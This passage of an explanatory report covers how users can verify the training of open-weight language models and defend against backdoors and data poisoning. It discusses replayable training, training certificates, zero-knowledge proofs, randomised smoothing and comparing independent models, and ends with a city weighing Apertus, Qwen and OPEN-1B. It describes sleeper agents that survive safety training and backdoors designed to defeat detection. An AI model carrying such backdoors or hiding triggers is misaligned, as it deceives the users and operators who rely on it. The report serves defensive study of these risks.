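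Repeatable training cost about five times as much as normal training, even though OPEN-1B did many of its calculations at 8 bits to save time. At the usual 16 bits on one machine, repeatable training was 12 times slower. Partly because of the expense, OPEN-1B trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 50.1 on ten benchmarks, against OLMo's 61.5. Donaghy and colleagues call their library of repeatable operations proprietary, so auditors should find out whether they can read its code before relying on the library.

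A complete audit would show that the declared data and recipe produced OPEN-1B's weights, but not that the data was safe. About 80% of that data is filtered web text, and if someone had planted documents there to create a backdoor, every replay of the training would reproduce it.

### Certificates and mathematical proofs

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a check that requires much less computation. A recording program takes a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, links these records in a signed chain, and replays a random sample of steps to see whether they followed the declared method. The fingerprint is designed so that a trainer who tampers with the weights between steps must either change very many of them or leave a visible mismatch. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, the check increased training time by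 at most 19%.

The recording program runs on the trainer's own computers, so the practical version relies on the trainer being unable to forge or alter it. Liu and Sharma scrambled part of its code to make this hard, so users have to trust software they can't easily read. The certificate also takes the starting weights as given. Someone would have to check separately where those came from, because the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues enter through such starting values.

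Other methods avoid exact replay. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor looks for departures from the declared recipe by examining how the model's output layer reacts to small changes in its input. This made attacks much less successful even when up to 10% of the training data contained triggers. But a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge dataset would leave a much fainter trace, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that statistical checks on training can miss them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses companies that fine-tune private models for clients. It proposes that the company record hashes during training and that clients later have sampled parts of the training recomputed in secure hardware.

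The strongest guarantee would be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. A supplier could use one to prove that it followed a declared recipe while keeping its data secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than pretraining. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for full training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image classifier. At that rate, proving all of OPEN-1B's steps would take more than two years, and each of its steps involves far more work than the classifier's.

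Liang and colleagues therefore have the supplier prove what score its weights get on a test instead. The supplier commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to them. The researchers timed the main calculations, which took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and an auditor could check the proof in under half a second. This is useful when the weights are secret, but someone who has downloaded a model can run the test themselves. Either way, a good score doesn't rule out a trigger that the tester never thought to try.

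The largest models whose training outsiders can check step by step have about 2 billion weights. The largest Apertus model is 35 times that size.

### Protection that does not depend on detection

Most users can't verify any of this, but they can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further. Clean preference training disabled one planted trigger in an experiment described earlier, but sleeper agents survived several kinds of safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can build some backdoors that persist through the usual small adjustments to the weights. A developer who needs to fine-tune a model anyway may get some protection by doing so, but can't measure how much.

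If a backdoor depends on tiny, exact changes to an input, a user can try to disrupt it at run time with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows roughly how large the hidden changes are. A supplier who expects the noise can design the backdoor to need changes so large that the noise required to defeat it would ruin the model's ordinary answers. The method also depends on a sound random number generator, and it suits images and tables of numbers better than text. A user could reword a prompt instead, but a trigger that depends on the prompt's subject would still work.

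A user can also give the same task to two models of independent origin and investigate when they disagree. One supplier's secret trigger should not work on the other's model. Running both models at least doubles the computing cost, and independence is hard to establish when American companies release fine-tuned Chinese models and Chinese companies may have trained on American models' answers. Two models can also learn the same trigger from poisoned web pages that both suppliers collected. Comparison works best when there are only a few possible answers, as with a loan decision. Two models without backdoors will almost always write different code for the same program, so it makes more sense to test what each program does.

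Checking the output is the most dependable protection for code, because reviewers can look for a missing login check without knowing why the model left it out. It is worth doing for any model, with or without a backdoor. However, reviews and attack tests take time, and automated scanners miss many flaws. Reviewers would also struggle to find a flaw that only one party could exploit. For example, a program that used Dual EC with a doctored constant would pass every ordinary test.

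Review also has to happen before the output takes effect. If a model runs commands itself, a harmful command may do damage before anyone reads it. An operator can reduce this risk by running the model in an isolated environment, denying it access to passwords and private files, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These limits help against both backdoors and ordinary errors.

### What the law would reveal

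The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using an official template. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties, but not from this one. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems.

A user can learn from such a summary which large collections a supplier used and whether other models wrote some of the data. The user could not use it to detect 250 planted documents among billions, or to confirm that the listed data produced the downloaded file. The Apertus team followed the EU template for its first models, but outsiders can learn far more from its published data and code than from the information the template asks for.

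An outside audit could go further, depending on what the auditor examines. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own safety policies, users learn almost nothing from a clean report about how a particular set of weights was produced. An auditor with access to the private data could search it for planted text, compare the released file's hash with the company's training records, and rerun some training steps, at least approximately. For users of open models, the report would need to include the hash of the checkpoint the auditor examined, because many altered copies of the same model often circulate.

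### A city chooses a base model

Suppose a city government wants to run a model on its own servers to draft replies to residents and help its programmers. It considers Apertus 1.5 with 70 billion weights, OPEN-1B, and a popular Qwen model. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares models by how much their makers release, could help it draw up such a list.

| What the city wants to know | Qwen | Apertus 1.5 | OPEN-1B |
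|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | Yes, if there is a signature or published hash | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, from the published hashes |
| What data did the supplier say it used? | Only in outline | In full | In full |
| Did that data alone produce the weights? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes for pretraining, if auditors replay every step |
| Did someone plant documents in the data? | Can't search it | Can search, but might miss them | Can search, but might miss them |
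| Does the model contain a trigger? | Only if a scanner finds one | Only if a scanner finds one | Only if a scanner finds one |

The city can learn the most about how OPEN-1B was trained, but that model is too weak for the job. With Apertus, the city, or a university working for it, could search the training data for the source of a suspicious behaviour. Qwen might write better code, which the city can test on its own tasks. If the two perform about equally well, the open data is a good reason to choose Apertus.

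With either model, the city should download the original weights, record their hash, and make its own compressed copy if it needs one. It can test the exact version it will use and keep that version until it has tested a replacement. Staff should read the model's drafts before sending them, and programmers should review its code and test it against attacks, as they would a stranger's code. The city can't rule out a trigger in either model, so it should also decide which records and systems the model can reach.
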